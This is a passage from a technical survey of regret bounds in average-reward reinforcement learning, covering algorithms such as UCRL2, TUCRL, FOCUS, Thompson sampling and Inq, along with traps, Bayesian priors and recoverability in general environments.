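UCRL2 fails when a weakly communicating MDP contains states that the agent can never enter. The algorithm has no data about such a state, so in some plausible MDP the state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the agent has a tiny chance of reaching it from any other state. Gain is a long-run average that no finite delay can change, so the optimistic gain is 1 however tiny the chance. The agent keeps choosing policies for their supposed chance of reaching this state and ignores the rewards it could really get. More data makes the supposed chance smaller but never zero, so regret grows linearly.

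Unreachable states are common because designers usually describe a state by listing several quantities and allowing every combination of their values. Fruit and colleagues give the example of a car in a valley, described by position and velocity. The car can't be moving right at the left-hand edge of the track, because it would have had to pick up speed from beyond the edge. In a standard taxi simulation, 100 of the 500 states are unreachable.

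REGAL.C can handle this if its limit on H is sensible, because a model whose paradise takes very long to reach has an enormous span. Fruit and colleagues propose TUCRL, which needs no such limit. Once the agent has tried an action more than about √(t/(SA)) times by step t without ever reaching a new state, TUCRL sets the probability of reaching one through that action to zero. With 10 states and 4 actions, the threshold is 316 tries after 4 million steps and 3,162 after 400 million. An action tried 1,000 times is therefore ruled out as a route to new states at the earlier step but allowed again at the later one, so the agent eventually reconsiders rare transitions.

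TUCRL's regret is of order D S √(AT) plus a lower-order term, where D and S are computed over the communicating states only. The agent must start in one of these states. The result extends to multichain MDPs if the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach, so it does not cover MDPs where the agent can get trapped.

When the taxi simulation included the unreachable states, UCRL2's regret grew linearly, while TUCRL learned. With those states removed, the two did about equally well. SCAL, a practical version of REGAL.C, did better than TUCRL by using prior knowledge of the span. Fruit and colleagues multiplied the confidence margins by 0.01 in these runs, so the results illustrate the mechanism, not the performance of the exact algorithms in the theorems.

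In a communicating MDP, TUCRL eventually behaves like UCRL2, and its regret grows logarithmically. If some states are unreachable, its regret keeps growing like √T. Fruit and colleagues prove that an algorithm without prior knowledge can avoid this only by learning extremely slowly in other MDPs. Suppose an agent can safely get a reward of 0.5 per step, or try an action that gives no reward but leads, with an unknown probability ε, to a state where it can get 1 per step. If ε is zero, every try adds to regret, so logarithmic regret allows only about log T tries. But if ε is 0.001, the agent needs around 1,000 tries to reach the better state, and an agent that makes ln T tries in T steps needs e^1000 steps to make that many. No algorithm can have logarithmic regret when ε is zero and also learn in a time polynomial in 1/ε when it isn't. Fruit and colleagues argue for giving up logarithmic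 regret, which seems right, since e^1000 steps is far longer than any agent will run.

### Closing the gap to the lower bound

Ortner (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning via Markov Chain Concentration*, removes the excess factor of √S by treating each stationary policy as an arm of a bandit. His algorithm, OSP, doesn't have to run a policy to evaluate it, since it can piece together a sample run from past observations. The regret is at most

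10 log(16T²/δ) √(t_mix SAT)

where t_mix is the mixing time, the number of steps after which the state's distribution is close to stationary under even the slowest policy, wherever the agent started. This requires that every policy's chain settle down to a single stationary distribution, which is close to ergodicity in the strict sense.

Ortner presents the result as a simple way to get the optimal rate, not as a practical method. OSP needs an upper limit on the mixing time as input, and it loops over every policy. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are about a million policies. The regret bound also holds only for very large T. Even if the process mixes in 10 steps and every policy visits every state at least a tenth of the time, T must be at least about 7 × 10¹⁷ for δ = 0.05.

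The mixing time also depends on policies that the agent has no reason to use. If one policy keeps a robot in a corner for 1,000 steps on average, that policy mixes slowly, even though the robot could leave immediately by following another policy. The diameter and the bias span are therefore better measures of how much reward a mistake can lose.

*Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (Zhang and Ji, 2019) gave the first regret bound for weakly communicating MDPs that matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, of order √(HSAT). The method builds on the fact that an agent that knew the bias of every state would face only a separate bandit problem in each state. The agent can estimate differences in bias from its own trajectory. If it acts optimally from state x until it reaches state y, the expected total reward it collects above the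 average equals the bias of x minus the bias of y. The paper's algorithm, EBF, uses these estimates to rule out many MDPs that UCRL2 would keep in its set of plausible MDPs. However, EBF requires an upper bound on H as input, and there is no known efficient way to carry out its planning step.

Boone and Zhang solved both problems in 2024 with PMEVI-DT, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and needs no prior knowledge of H. It also estimates the bias from data, but it uses the estimates during planning, restricting the values to the plausible range at every iteration. It caps the span at T^(1/5), so the guarantee applies only once T is at least H⁵. The bound has a second term proportional to T^(9/20), which grows slightly more slowly than √T but has much larger factors.

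### The cost of not knowing the span

*Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann, 2024) proves that the agent can't reliably avoid the need for a supplied limit on H by estimating H first. For any number of samples, there is an ergodic MDP with three states and two actions where finding a tight upper limit on H takes more samples than that, even with a simulator that can try any action in any state. In the paper's example, which of two policies is optimal depends on whether a certain reward is above or below 0.5. The bias span is 0.5 in one case and huge in the other, so the agent can't tell which it is when the reward is very close to 0.5. The diameter depends only on the transitions, and the paper shows how to estimate it to within a factor of four from a limited number of samples.

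In March 2026, Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, worked out how much this ignorance costs. Their algorithm, FOCUS, plans with a discount factor of 1 − 1/T, so close to 1 that discounted and average reward nearly agree. It also clips its value estimates so that no two states differ by more than a set limit. In weakly communicating MDPs, with a suitable limit, its regret is of order

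√(SA × Var)

plus lower-order terms, where Var adds up, over all the steps of the run, the variance in the value of the next state. In a deterministic MDP, Var is zero, and an agent that knows H has a regret that grows only logarithmically with T. In the worst case, Var is about H × T, which gives the optimal √(HSAT) again.

The lower-order terms are of order H S²A if the agent knows H and H²S³A if it doesn't. Zamir and colleagues prove that the square on H is unavoidable in the second case, using two MDPs that differ in one transition. In state 1, the agent can stay and earn 0.5, or try to leave, which earns nothing and succeeds with probability 1/B. In state 2, it can earn 1. In one MDP it can then remain in state 2 forever, so H = B, and in the other it goes straight back to state 1, so H = 0.5. An agent that doesn't know H has to reach state 2 to find out which MDP it is in, and loses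 about B/2 in expected reward on the way. If it is then sent back to state 1, it can't recover that loss. An agent that knows H = 0.5 can avoid the loss by staying in state 1.

Setting a limit on H therefore assumes that no distant state in the environment is worth a long search that loses a lot of reward. If the limit is wrong, the agent may never look for the best states.

Zamir and colleagues compare algorithms by their burn-in, the number of steps after which the regret bound grows at the optimal rate. For S = 10, A = 4 and H = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, the burn-in is about 10⁷² steps for PMEVI-DT, 4 × 10⁷ for FOCUS without knowledge of H, and 4 × 10⁵ with it.

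| Algorithm | Class of MDP | Leading term of regret | Must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | Communicating | D S √(AT) | – |
| REGAL.C | Weakly communicating | H S √(AT) | Limit on H |
| TUCRL | Weakly communicating, starting in the communicating part | D S √(AT), communicating states only | – |
| OSP | Every policy mixes | √(t_mix SAT) | Limit on t_mix, T |
| EBF | Weakly communicating | √(HSAT) | Limit on H, T |
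| PMEVI-DT | Weakly communicating | √(HSAT) | T |
| FOCUS | Weakly communicating | √(SA × Var), at most about √(HSAT) | T; a limit on H helps |

### A state that is almost a trap

All of these results assume that the agent can get back to the good states, but not that it can do so quickly. Expected regret can never exceed T, so the UCRL2 bound is informative only when it is below T. For an MDP with 10 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 100, with δ = 0.05, this first happens at about T = 1.3 × 10¹¹ steps, or four years for an agent that acts a thousand times a second.

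If one state is changed so that the agent escapes from it with a probability of only one in a million per step, whatever it does, the MDP is still communicating and the theorem still applies. The diameter, however, grows by a factor of 10,000, to about a million. The bound now first falls below T at about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ steps, or 700 million years for the same agent, which is more than 100 million times as long as before.

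Much of this comes from looseness in the UCRL2 analysis. Without constants and logarithms, UCRL2's bound falls below T at 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, while the bound for FOCUS with a known span of a million falls below T at around 5 × 10⁸. But Zamir and colleagues also show a limit on what better algorithms can do. For any learner, there is an MDP with a diameter of at most D on which its expected regret is at least T/4 for every T up to DSA/32. With 10 states and 4 actions, this upper limit on T is 125 steps for a diameter of 100 and 1.25 million steps for a diameter of a million.

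How bad the state is also matters. If the agent gets no reward there but could get 1 per step elsewhere, H is about a million, as is the diameter D. If the reward there is 0.999 per step, the agent loses only about 1,000 in total by getting stuck. A bound based on H reflects this smaller loss, but one based on D does not.

If the state gives no reward, an agent that runs for only a thousand steps is in the same position as the robot whose way back from C worked once in a million attempts. A regret bound for communicating MDPs still holds for this agent but gives no useful guarantee. Anyone relying on such a bound therefore needs to compare the length of the run with the diameter or the bias span, as well as check that the MDP is communicating.

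## Why traps rule out small regret

If a state gives little reward and no policy can leave it, the diameter is infinite, and the bounds for communicating MDPs no longer limit the agent's losses. The two-door "Heaven or Hell" problem shows that, without further assumptions, every algorithm has linear regret in some environment.

### The proof

Let the rewards behind the doors again be 1 and 0 per step, with the good door on the left in environment A and on the right in environment B. Going through a door takes one step and earns nothing. A learner that doesn't know which environment it is in goes left with some probability p. This p is the same in both environments, because the learner has seen nothing that could tell them apart. The best policy earns T − 1 in either case, so the learner's regret is

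(1 − p)(T − 1) in A, and p(T − 1) in B

The two add up to T − 1 for any p, so at least one of them is (T − 1)/2 or more. The proof depends on the algorithm only through p, so more memory or computing power would not change the result.

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) used this example to show that no single agent can perform well in every environment. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) has a version in which the agent earns 1 per step for as long as it repeats one action, and 0 forever once it takes the other. The agent can tell from its first reward which action is good, which is all it needs to learn, but by then it may already be in the trap.

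Small regret is still possible if the agent can find out which door is bad before it goes through one. Suppose the bad door is still a trap, but a sign in front of the doors points to the good door with probability 0.8 each time the agent looks, and each look takes one step. An agent that looks 77 times and follows the majority chooses the bad door with a probability of less than one in a million. Its regret over a million steps is below 80. The number of looks it needs grows only like log T, where T is the total number of steps.

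Irreversibility alone does not make a trap. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of mixing cream into coffee, which nobody can undo but the drinker may well want. The thesis calls a multichain MDP "irrecoverable" only if its parts have different optimal gains, and concludes that a learner cannot then achieve sublinear regret. This conclusion also requires that the learner cannot tell beforehand which actions lead to the worse part.

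### Learnable classes

An agent that always goes left has no regret in environment A, so the impossibility concerns sets of environments rather than single ones. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls a class of environments learnable if a single algorithm guarantees sublinear regret in every environment of the class without being told which one it is in.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses a discounted version of this definition, in which a class of environments is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, whose regret goes to zero in every environment of the class as γ approaches 1. The discounted total has to be rescaled to stay within fixed limits for this to make sense. When γ is close to 1, an agent has a long time to make up for early mistakes, so only lasting damage counts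 toward regret in the limit.

Size is not what makes a class unlearnable. The class that contains only A and B is not learnable, but any class of bandits is, even an infinite one. So is any class of communicating MDPs with finitely many states, including those where the agent sees only part of the current state. The essay also states that a countable class is learnable whenever all its finite subsets are. An agent can work through a list of the environments, preparing for the first few in a short run and for more of them in a longer one.

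Any class of environments that contains A and B is also unlearnable, because a guarantee for the larger class would cover A and B too. This includes the class of all environments and the class of all MDPs with three states and two actions, which are enough to describe the doors and what lies behind them. Therefore, no refinement of UCRL2 or its successors can extend their guarantees to all multichain MDPs.

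### When every learner has linear regret

If no algorithm can have sublinear regret, the growth rate of regret no longer separates good learners from bad ones, but its size still can. Suppose the learner has a third action available in front of the doors, and knows that this action gives a reward of 0.6 per step forever. The table shows the regret of four learners, excluding the first step.

| Learner | Regret in A | Regret in B | Average |
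|---|---|---|---|
| Goes left | 0 | T | 0.5T |
| Goes right | T | 0 | 0.5T |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5T | 0.5T | 0.5T |
| Takes the safe action | 0.4T | 0.4T | 0.4T |

The safe action gives the best guarantee. Its regret is 0.4T in both A and B, which adds up to 0.8T, while the regrets of either door add up to T. Any random mixture of the three therefore has a sum of at least 0.8T, so its regret is at least 0.4T in one of the environments. If the safe action paid only 0.3, its regret would be 0.7T in both, and tossing a coin to choose a door would be better. The growth rate of regret doesn't reflect the safe action's advantage, because the learner that takes it fails by that measure just as the others do, and an agent that always goes left has zero regret if A is the true environment.

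Optimistic algorithms make the wrong choice here. Before the agent has tried the doors, UCRL2's most favorable model has a reward of 1 per step behind one of them, so the agent goes through a door instead of taking a certain 0.6. If the reward turns out to be lower, the agent corrects its model, but it cannot go back and use the correction.

The growth rate of regret can also make an agent look better than it is. Hutter describes an agent that has to find the one correct answer among many, where wrong answers earn nothing. With a million possible answers, an agent that tries them one after another has a regret of at most 999,999, however long it runs, so its regret is sublinear. But if every answer is equally likely to be correct, it has only about a 1% chance of earning anything in a run of 10,000 steps. An agent with a guaranteed 0.6 per step earns 6,000 in the same time, although its regret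 may be linear.

### How small risks add up

In practice, an agent more often faces many unknown actions, each probably harmless, than a choice as stark as the two doors. Suppose it tries 100 such actions once each, and each has an independent 1% chance of leading into a trap. The agent's chance of avoiding every trap is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a 99% chance, the risk per action would have to be only about 0.01%.

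Plaut and colleagues use this multiplication in their model of catastrophe. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened so far, and the chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these probabilities. They therefore want the total regret for catastrophe, not just the average per step, to go to zero as the run gets longer.

Ordinary exploration falls far short of this standard. Agents commonly take a random action with a probability that falls over time, such as 1/√t at step t. In a bandit, these actions add only about √T to the total regret, which is sublinear. Over a million steps, the agent would take about 2,000 of them. If each carried a 1% risk of a trap, its chance of surviving them all would be about two in a billion. With a probability of 1/t² instead, the agent would have about a 98% chance of surviving forever, but it would take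 fewer than two random actions on average, ever, and learn almost nothing from them.

(The calculation assumes that the risk is new each time. In a small MDP with deterministic transitions, an action that was safe once stays safe in the same state, and the danger ends when the agent has tried everything. An agent that keeps meeting new situations has no such end in sight.)

Kosoy observes that algorithms designed for sublinear regret over sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random. They can still have sublinear regret if the definition of regret excludes the reward they lose to a trap after entering it. Cohen and colleagues prove a related result for agents guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any computable environment.

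### Averaging over a prior

A Bayesian would object that the proof asks for too much. An agent rarely has to do well in every conceivable environment, and if it has beliefs about which ones are likely, it can aim to do well on average. Let w(ν) be the prior probability of environment ν. The Bayesian regret is the weighted average

Bayesian regret(T) = Σ w(ν) × Regret(T) in ν

and the policy that minimizes it is Bayes-optimal. Such a policy gives a definite answer in the example with the safe action. If the agent believes in A with probability w, going left has an expected reward of w per step and going right 1 − w. It should go left if w is above 0.6, go right if w is below 0.4, and take the safe action in between.

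Bayes-optimal policies also weigh the reward lost by exploring against the reward gained, a tradeoff that growth rates don't measure. In an example from Leike, one known arm of a bandit gives a reward slightly below 1, one of the others gives exactly 1, and the rest give nothing. Suppose the known arm gives 0.999 and there are 1,000 others. In a run of 1,000 steps, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the known arm and has a regret of 1. Thompson sampling, a popular method that draws a model at random from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if it were true, tries about half of the other arms first and has a regret of about 500. Searching for the best arm gains more reward than it loses only in runs of more than about half a million steps.

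Averaging does not make an unlearnable class learnable, however. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, when the prior gives every environment in a countable class a positive probability, the Bayesian regret goes to zero if and only if the regret goes to zero in each environment. The "only if" direction holds because regret is never negative, so a weighted sum of regrets can go to zero only if every term does. With the two doors and no safe action, the smallest possible Bayesian regret is T times the probability of the less likely environment, so an agent that is 90% sure of A has a Bayesian regret of at least 0.1T.

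The more serious difficulty is that which agent is judged better now depends on the prior. If one designer gives A a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.3, their agents go through opposite doors. Each designer expects a regret of 0.3T from their own agent and 0.7T from the other. In a bandit, the two agents would come to agree after enough pulls, but here they must choose a door before seeing any evidence, and no later decision matters.

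Leike shows that a prior can keep a Bayes-optimal agent in a bad habit forever. Suppose the habit yields a reward of 0.1 per step, and the prior assigns 95% probability to environments where any departure from it leads to zero reward forever. A departure then has an expected reward of at most 0.05 per step, so the Bayes-optimal choice is to keep to the habit. While the agent does so, it sees what it would see if departures were harmless, so its beliefs never change. If a departure would have yielded 1 per step, the agent gets 0.9 less reward per step forever. Leike calls such a prior "dogmatic", although it rules out no environment. He proves that one exists for any computable policy whose expected future reward stays above some threshold. One of his examples is an agent that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly and so does worse than random guessing.

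An agent's score also depends on the prior. For any deterministic Bayes-optimal agent, Leike constructs another prior under which that agent earns almost nothing while other agents earn almost the maximum. This prior puts most of its probability on an environment where the agent's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. Leike applies this result to AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent that is Bayes-optimal over all computable environments, and concludes that AIXI is optimal only relative to the choice of prior.

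These priors are contrived, and a designer who knows something about the environment would not choose them. But Leike found no satisfactory way to identify a natural prior for general environments. Bayes-optimality is a reasonable standard for acting on beliefs, but it does not protect an agent whose beliefs about traps are wrong, and those are the beliefs an agent has the least opportunity to correct.

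### Assumptions that make small regret possible

Plaut and colleagues describe a dilemma in which an untried action could lead to paradise, so the agent can't ignore it, but could also lead to disaster, so the agent can't risk it. They group the ways to resolve this dilemma into three kinds of assumption: the agent can recover from all errors, it has enough prior knowledge, or it can get outside help.

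The usual assumption is that the agent can recover from its mistakes. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* considers a variant of resets in which the agent gets several starts and its regret should be sublinear in the number of starts instead of the number of steps. If there are two doors and one is good, a single failed start reveals which. If there are k doors and one is good, an agent that tries them in turn wastes (k − 1)/2 starts on average. The thesis conjectures that in general the expected regret grows at least in proportion to the number of separate parts of the MDP.

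Another way to assume recovery is to judge the agent only from the state it has reached. Hutter thought it fairer to count choosing the wrong door as one wrong decision, since the agent could not have known better. This is fair to the agent, but it is a poor measure of the damage done.

Kosoy objects that assuming an agent can recover from its mistakes is unacceptable for a spaceship or a surgical robot, unless a simulation captures everything that matters about the real task. How badly an algorithm fails when its assumptions are false also matters. Cohen and colleagues point out that algorithms built for Gaussian noise often do only slightly worse on real noise, while algorithms built for ergodic environments may fail catastrophically in real ones.

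Prior knowledge can be a list of forbidden actions or a policy known to be safe. Plaut and colleagues cite work of both kinds, and note that the work based on a safe policy also resets the agent periodically. Knowing a safe policy is not enough for small regret. In the example above, the learner can avoid disaster by taking the third action, which is known to be safe, but it still loses 0.4T compared with choosing the good door.

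An agent with outside help can ask a mentor which door to take. Kosoy regards this as a way of passing on prior knowledge. She argues that the knowledge already exists for any task a person can do, and the difficulty is getting it into the algorithm. Much of it is intuitive and hard to specify formally, which is a reason to let the agent ask as it goes. If the mentor doesn't know what is behind the doors either, the agent's regret is still at least (T − 1)/2 in one of the two environments.

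## Environments that depend on the whole history

In the examples so far, a trap was a state in a small MDP, and anyone with the transition graph could find it. Many environments have no useful graph because the same state never occurs twice. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, give the example of a chatbot whose conversation partner never returns to an earlier state. UCRL2 and its successors learn by counting how often they have tried each action in each state, and in such environments no count would exceed one.

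### Histories in place of states

The general model uses the whole history in place of a state. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. An environment is a function that takes a history and an action and gives the probability of each possible next percept. A policy takes a history and gives the probability of each action. MDPs are the special case in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. The robot whose motors wear out fits the general model without changes, because the history includes every movement that wore them down.

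Cohen and colleagues (2020) describe a simple environment that no finite set of states can represent. At every step, the agent answers "prime" or "composite" and gets a reward of 1 if the answer correctly describes the step's number.

The agent knows only that its environment belongs to some countable class, such as all environments whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. The class of all such computable environments includes the two-door problem, so no agent can have sublinear regret in every environment in it.

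Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, define the value of a policy π after a history as

V(π, hₜ) = expected value of (γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …) / Γₜ

where hₜ is the history before step t, γₜ is the weight of the reward at step t, and Γₜ is the sum of the weights from step t on. Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1, so an agent that earns 0.5 per step forever always has a value of 0.5. Without the division, all values would shrink to zero and every policy would look optimal in the end.

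The weights determine how far ahead the agent looks. Its effective horizon is the number of steps that carry all but a small fraction ε of the remaining weight. The table shows the horizon for ε = 1% under three sets of weights.

| Weight of step t | Horizon at step 10,000 | Horizon at step 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99^t | 459 | 459 |
| e^(−√t)/√t | about 940 | about 9,200 |
| 1/(t(t + 1)) | 990,000 | 99,000,000 |

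The first row is ordinary geometric discounting, whose horizon never changes. In the second row the horizon grows, but more slowly than the agent's age. In the third it is always 99 times the agent's age.

### Acting optimally in the end

Let V\*(hₜ) be the highest value that any policy can have after the history hₜ, and let V(π, hₜ) be the value of the agent's policy π. The agent's shortfall is V\*(hₜ) − V(π, hₜ), and the agent is asymptotically optimal if its shortfall goes to zero in every environment of the class. Both terms start from the history the agent has produced, so damage already done doesn't count. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, point out that an agent which walks into an inescapable "hell" is optimal from then on, because no policy could do better there.

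There are three main versions of the property:

- Strong: the shortfall goes to zero with probability 1.
- In mean: the expected shortfall goes to zero.
- Weak: the average shortfall over all steps so far goes to zero with probability 1.

Strong optimality implies both weak optimality and optimality in mean, but neither of these implies the other. An agent that is optimal in mean may keep making serious mistakes forever if their probability approaches zero, while a weakly optimal agent may keep making them if the share of time they take up approaches zero.

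Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments, for any computable choice of weights. Suppose that "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives nothing, with γ = 0.99. About a quarter of the weight lies on the next 29 steps, so an agent about to go down 29 times in a row has a value of at most 0.37, while the optimal value is 0.5. A strongly optimal agent must therefore eventually stop making such runs. A second environment is identical until the agent has stopped, but after that any run of 29 "downs" makes "down" give a reward of 1 from then on. The agent never makes another such run, so its value stays at most 0.5, while always going down would be worth about 0.75.

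Weak optimality allows such runs. Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent for deterministic environments with geometric discounting. The agent goes through a list of all the environments in the class and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step n, it also starts a burst of about ln n random actions with probability 1/n. These bursts take up only about 95 of the first million steps, but their length grows without limit. They therefore eventually outlast any fixed horizon, and the agent will eventually happen to try any sequence of actions that matters.

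This balance fails if the agent is too far-sighted. With weights of 1/(t(t + 1)), an exploratory run has to last for a fixed fraction of the agent's life so far to make a difference, which keeps the average shortfall from going to zero. Lattimore and Hutter show that no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal in this case. Whatever the weights, no deterministic policy that a computer could run is weakly optimal either, because for each such policy, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy is about to choose.

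Asymptotic optimality is easier to achieve in smaller classes of environments. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) shows that optimism in the style of UCRL2 is enough when the class is finite, or infinite but compact. Roughly, a class is compact if finitely many environments can approximate all of its members to any desired accuracy.

### Thompson sampling and Inq

Leike and colleagues study a version of Thompson sampling that works for any countable class of environments. The agent draws an environment from its beliefs, follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. They prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean if its prior gives the true environment a positive probability. They do not need to restrict how fast the horizon grows.

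Leike gives the intuition in his thesis by sorting the possible environments into three groups. Some have an optimal policy that also does well in the true environment, so drawing one of them does no harm. Others promise more reward than is really available, and the agent finds this out when it follows their policy. The rest promise too little. Acting on one of these may never reveal the error, but the agent discovers it when it draws an environment from the first group and earns more than the pessimistic ones predicted. Since the true environment is in the first group and its probability doesn't go to zero, such draws keep happening. (The actual proof takes a different route, because in a random environment a disappointing reward may just be bad luck.)

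Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal because it commits to the policy it draws. Leike and colleagues describe an agent that can earn 0.5 per step by staying put, or take two unrewarded steps along a path that might have opened since it last looked. The path never opens, but the agent keeps drawing environments in which it has, though less and less often. Each time, after the first step, turning back would be best, but the agent keeps following the policy it drew. With γ = 0.9, its shortfall at that moment is at least 0.045, and this happens infinitely often.

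Random exploration without commitment avoids the problem, because a small chance of a bad action lowers the value only slightly. Leike and colleagues left open whether any random policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments. Three years later, Cohen and colleagues showed that the policy of their agent Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner) is. At most steps Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action. Otherwise it takes the next action of an "expedition", a plan for the next m steps chosen to change its beliefs as much as possible on average. The more Inq expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take the next action, and it decides again at every step whether to continue.

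The proof uses the fact that Inq's prior has finite entropy, which limits the total information Inq can expect to gain. The probability of exploring therefore goes to zero, which can happen only if Inq has little left to learn from expeditions of any length. By then it can predict the results of any plan over a fixed number of steps and pick the best one.

The last step works only if the horizon stays bounded, as it does with geometric discounting. If the horizon grows, it may grow faster than the agent's ability to predict. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

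The guarantee does not limit how long Inq may take. Inq takes each step of a ten-step expedition with a probability of at most 1/1,100, so the proof guarantees less than a 1 in 10³⁰ chance that it completes a given expedition. The full version of Inq is also not computable, but simplified versions can be run. Cohen and colleagues compared one with Thompson sampling on square grids with a single source of reward. The two did about equally well on a 10 × 10 grid, and Inq did better on a 20 × 20 grid. This is probably because the Thompson sampler often drew environments where the reward was too far away for its six-step planning, and then moved at random instead of looking at new cells.

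### From asymptotic optimality to sublinear regret

Asymptotic optimality ignores past damage and regret counts it, so a result that connects them has to assume that past damage stops mattering. Leike and colleagues call this assumption recoverability. An environment is recoverable if

sup over all π of | E[V\*(hₜ) under π\*] − E[V\*(hₜ) under π] | → 0 as t → ∞

where π\* is the optimal policy for the discounted value. The first expectation is the best achievable value for an agent that has acted optimally from the start. The second is the same quantity for an agent that followed some other policy π until step t. The environment is recoverable if the difference vanishes even for the worst choice of π.

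They prove that a policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear undiscounted regret in every recoverable environment if the weights are always positive and never increase, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than t.

To see why, compare the learner with any rival policy late in the run. The rival's value is at most the best achievable from the rival's own history. By recoverability, this is on average almost the same as the best achievable from the learner's history, and by asymptotic optimality, the learner's value is close to that. From some step t₀ on, the rival's lead in expected discounted reward is therefore less than ε. A lemma turns this into a bound on total reward:

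Regret(T) ≤ t₀ + ε(T − t₀ + 1) + N(1 + ε)/(1 − ε)

where N is the effective horizon at step T. Suppose the weights are e^(−√t)/√t, ε is 0.01 and t₀ is 100,000. Then N is about 29,000 after 10 million steps, and the regret is at most about 229,000, or 2.3% of the maximum possible reward. The catch is that t₀ is unknown, since asymptotic optimality doesn't say when the shortfall becomes small. The bounds for UCRL2 and its successors cover far fewer environments, but they can be worked out for a given run length.

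Each condition on the weights rules out a way of having low discounted loss and high regret. If some steps had zero weight, the agent could waste them without increasing its discounted loss. If the weights went up and down, it could save its high-loss actions for the steps with the least weight. If the horizon grew in proportion to t, a single period of exploration could take up a fixed fraction of the run.

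Since Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class. Unlike the results for MDPs, this result covers environments with no finite set of states.

The converse of the theorem is false. Leike and colleagues take a bandit with one arm that always gives 1 and another that always gives 0, and an agent that pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The agent makes only 20 such pulls in a million steps, so its regret grows logarithmically. But its shortfall at each of these steps is at least 1 − γ, so the shortfall doesn't converge to zero and the agent is not asymptotically optimal in mean, though it may still be weakly optimal. In an environment with traps, an agent can be asymptotically optimal and still have linear regret.

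Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment perfectly can have linear regret. In the earlier choice between earning 1 per step for ten steps before a dead end and earning 0.5 per step forever, the optimal policy for γ = 0.9 picks the dead end. Its shortfall is zero at every step, but its regret over T steps is 0.5T − 10. Learning would not reduce this regret, because it arises from the discounted objective giving less weight to future rewards than regret does.

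### Recoverability and ergodicity

Ergodicity, in either sense, concerns returning to states, whereas recoverability concerns returning to a high value by acting optimally, which an agent may do without revisiting earlier states. An environment with many irreversible transitions can therefore still be recoverable if every path leads to an equally good future.

Recoverability also depends on the weights, so it usually requires a growing horizon. Suppose an agent can earn 1 per step at one spot and 0.5 per step at another, with an unrewarded walk of three steps between them in either direction. This MDP is communicating, and the agent can undo any mistake within a few steps. With γ = 0.99, an agent at the worse spot can achieve a value of 0.99³, or about 0.97, compared with 1 at the better spot. This difference of 0.03 doesn't shrink over time, so the MDP is not recoverable. With weights of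 e^(−√t)/√t, the difference falls from about 0.015 at step 10,000 to 0.0015 at step 1,000,000, because the three steps make up a shrinking part of the horizon. Leike and colleagues state that with a growing horizon, every weakly communicating MDP with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the agent sees only part of the state.

With γ = 0.99 the failure is harmless, since the optimal policy walks to the better spot and loses only a few steps of reward. With γ = 0.5 the walk has a value of only 0.125, so an agent that starts at the worse spot maximizes its discounted return by staying there forever, and its regret grows as about 0.5T.

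The two guarantees therefore conflict, because Inq's proof requires a bounded horizon and recoverability in most communicating MDPs requires an unbounded one. Inq meets the stricter standard of optimality, but that doesn't imply sublinear regret in these MDPs. Thompson sampling meets a looser standard under any weights, so its horizon can grow at the right rate.

*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) uses the long-run average reward instead of discounting. Ryabko and Hutter imagine one person who has acted optimally from the beginning and another who has taken k arbitrary actions before learning how the environment works. The environment is value-stable if the second person can catch up with the first except for a loss that grows more slowly than k. The exact definition also requires the rewards to settle down to their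 averages at a uniform rate. For any countable class of value-stable environments, Ryabko and Hutter construct a single policy that attains the best long-run average in all of them. Every finite MDP that is ergodic in the weak sense is value-stable.

Recovery must be fast, not just possible. Ryabko and Hutter consider environments where action a always gives 1, and action b gives 0 until the agent has taken b more times in a row than it has taken a in total. After that, b gives a bonus reward of 2. In some of these environments the bonus becomes available only after a certain number of a's, and in one there is no bonus. To be sure of finding the bonus, an agent has to keep testing for it, and each test takes up at least half of the agent's steps so far. If there is no bonus, its average reward repeatedly falls to 0.5 or below, whereas always taking a would give an average of 1.

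Ryabko and Hutter also prove that, in environments with traps, an agent can secure the average reward that remains achievable after any finite sequence of actions, however bad, provided that it can always get back to this level fast enough. In the two-door example, that average is the zero behind the bad door, so the guarantee is trivial.

### Why an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything

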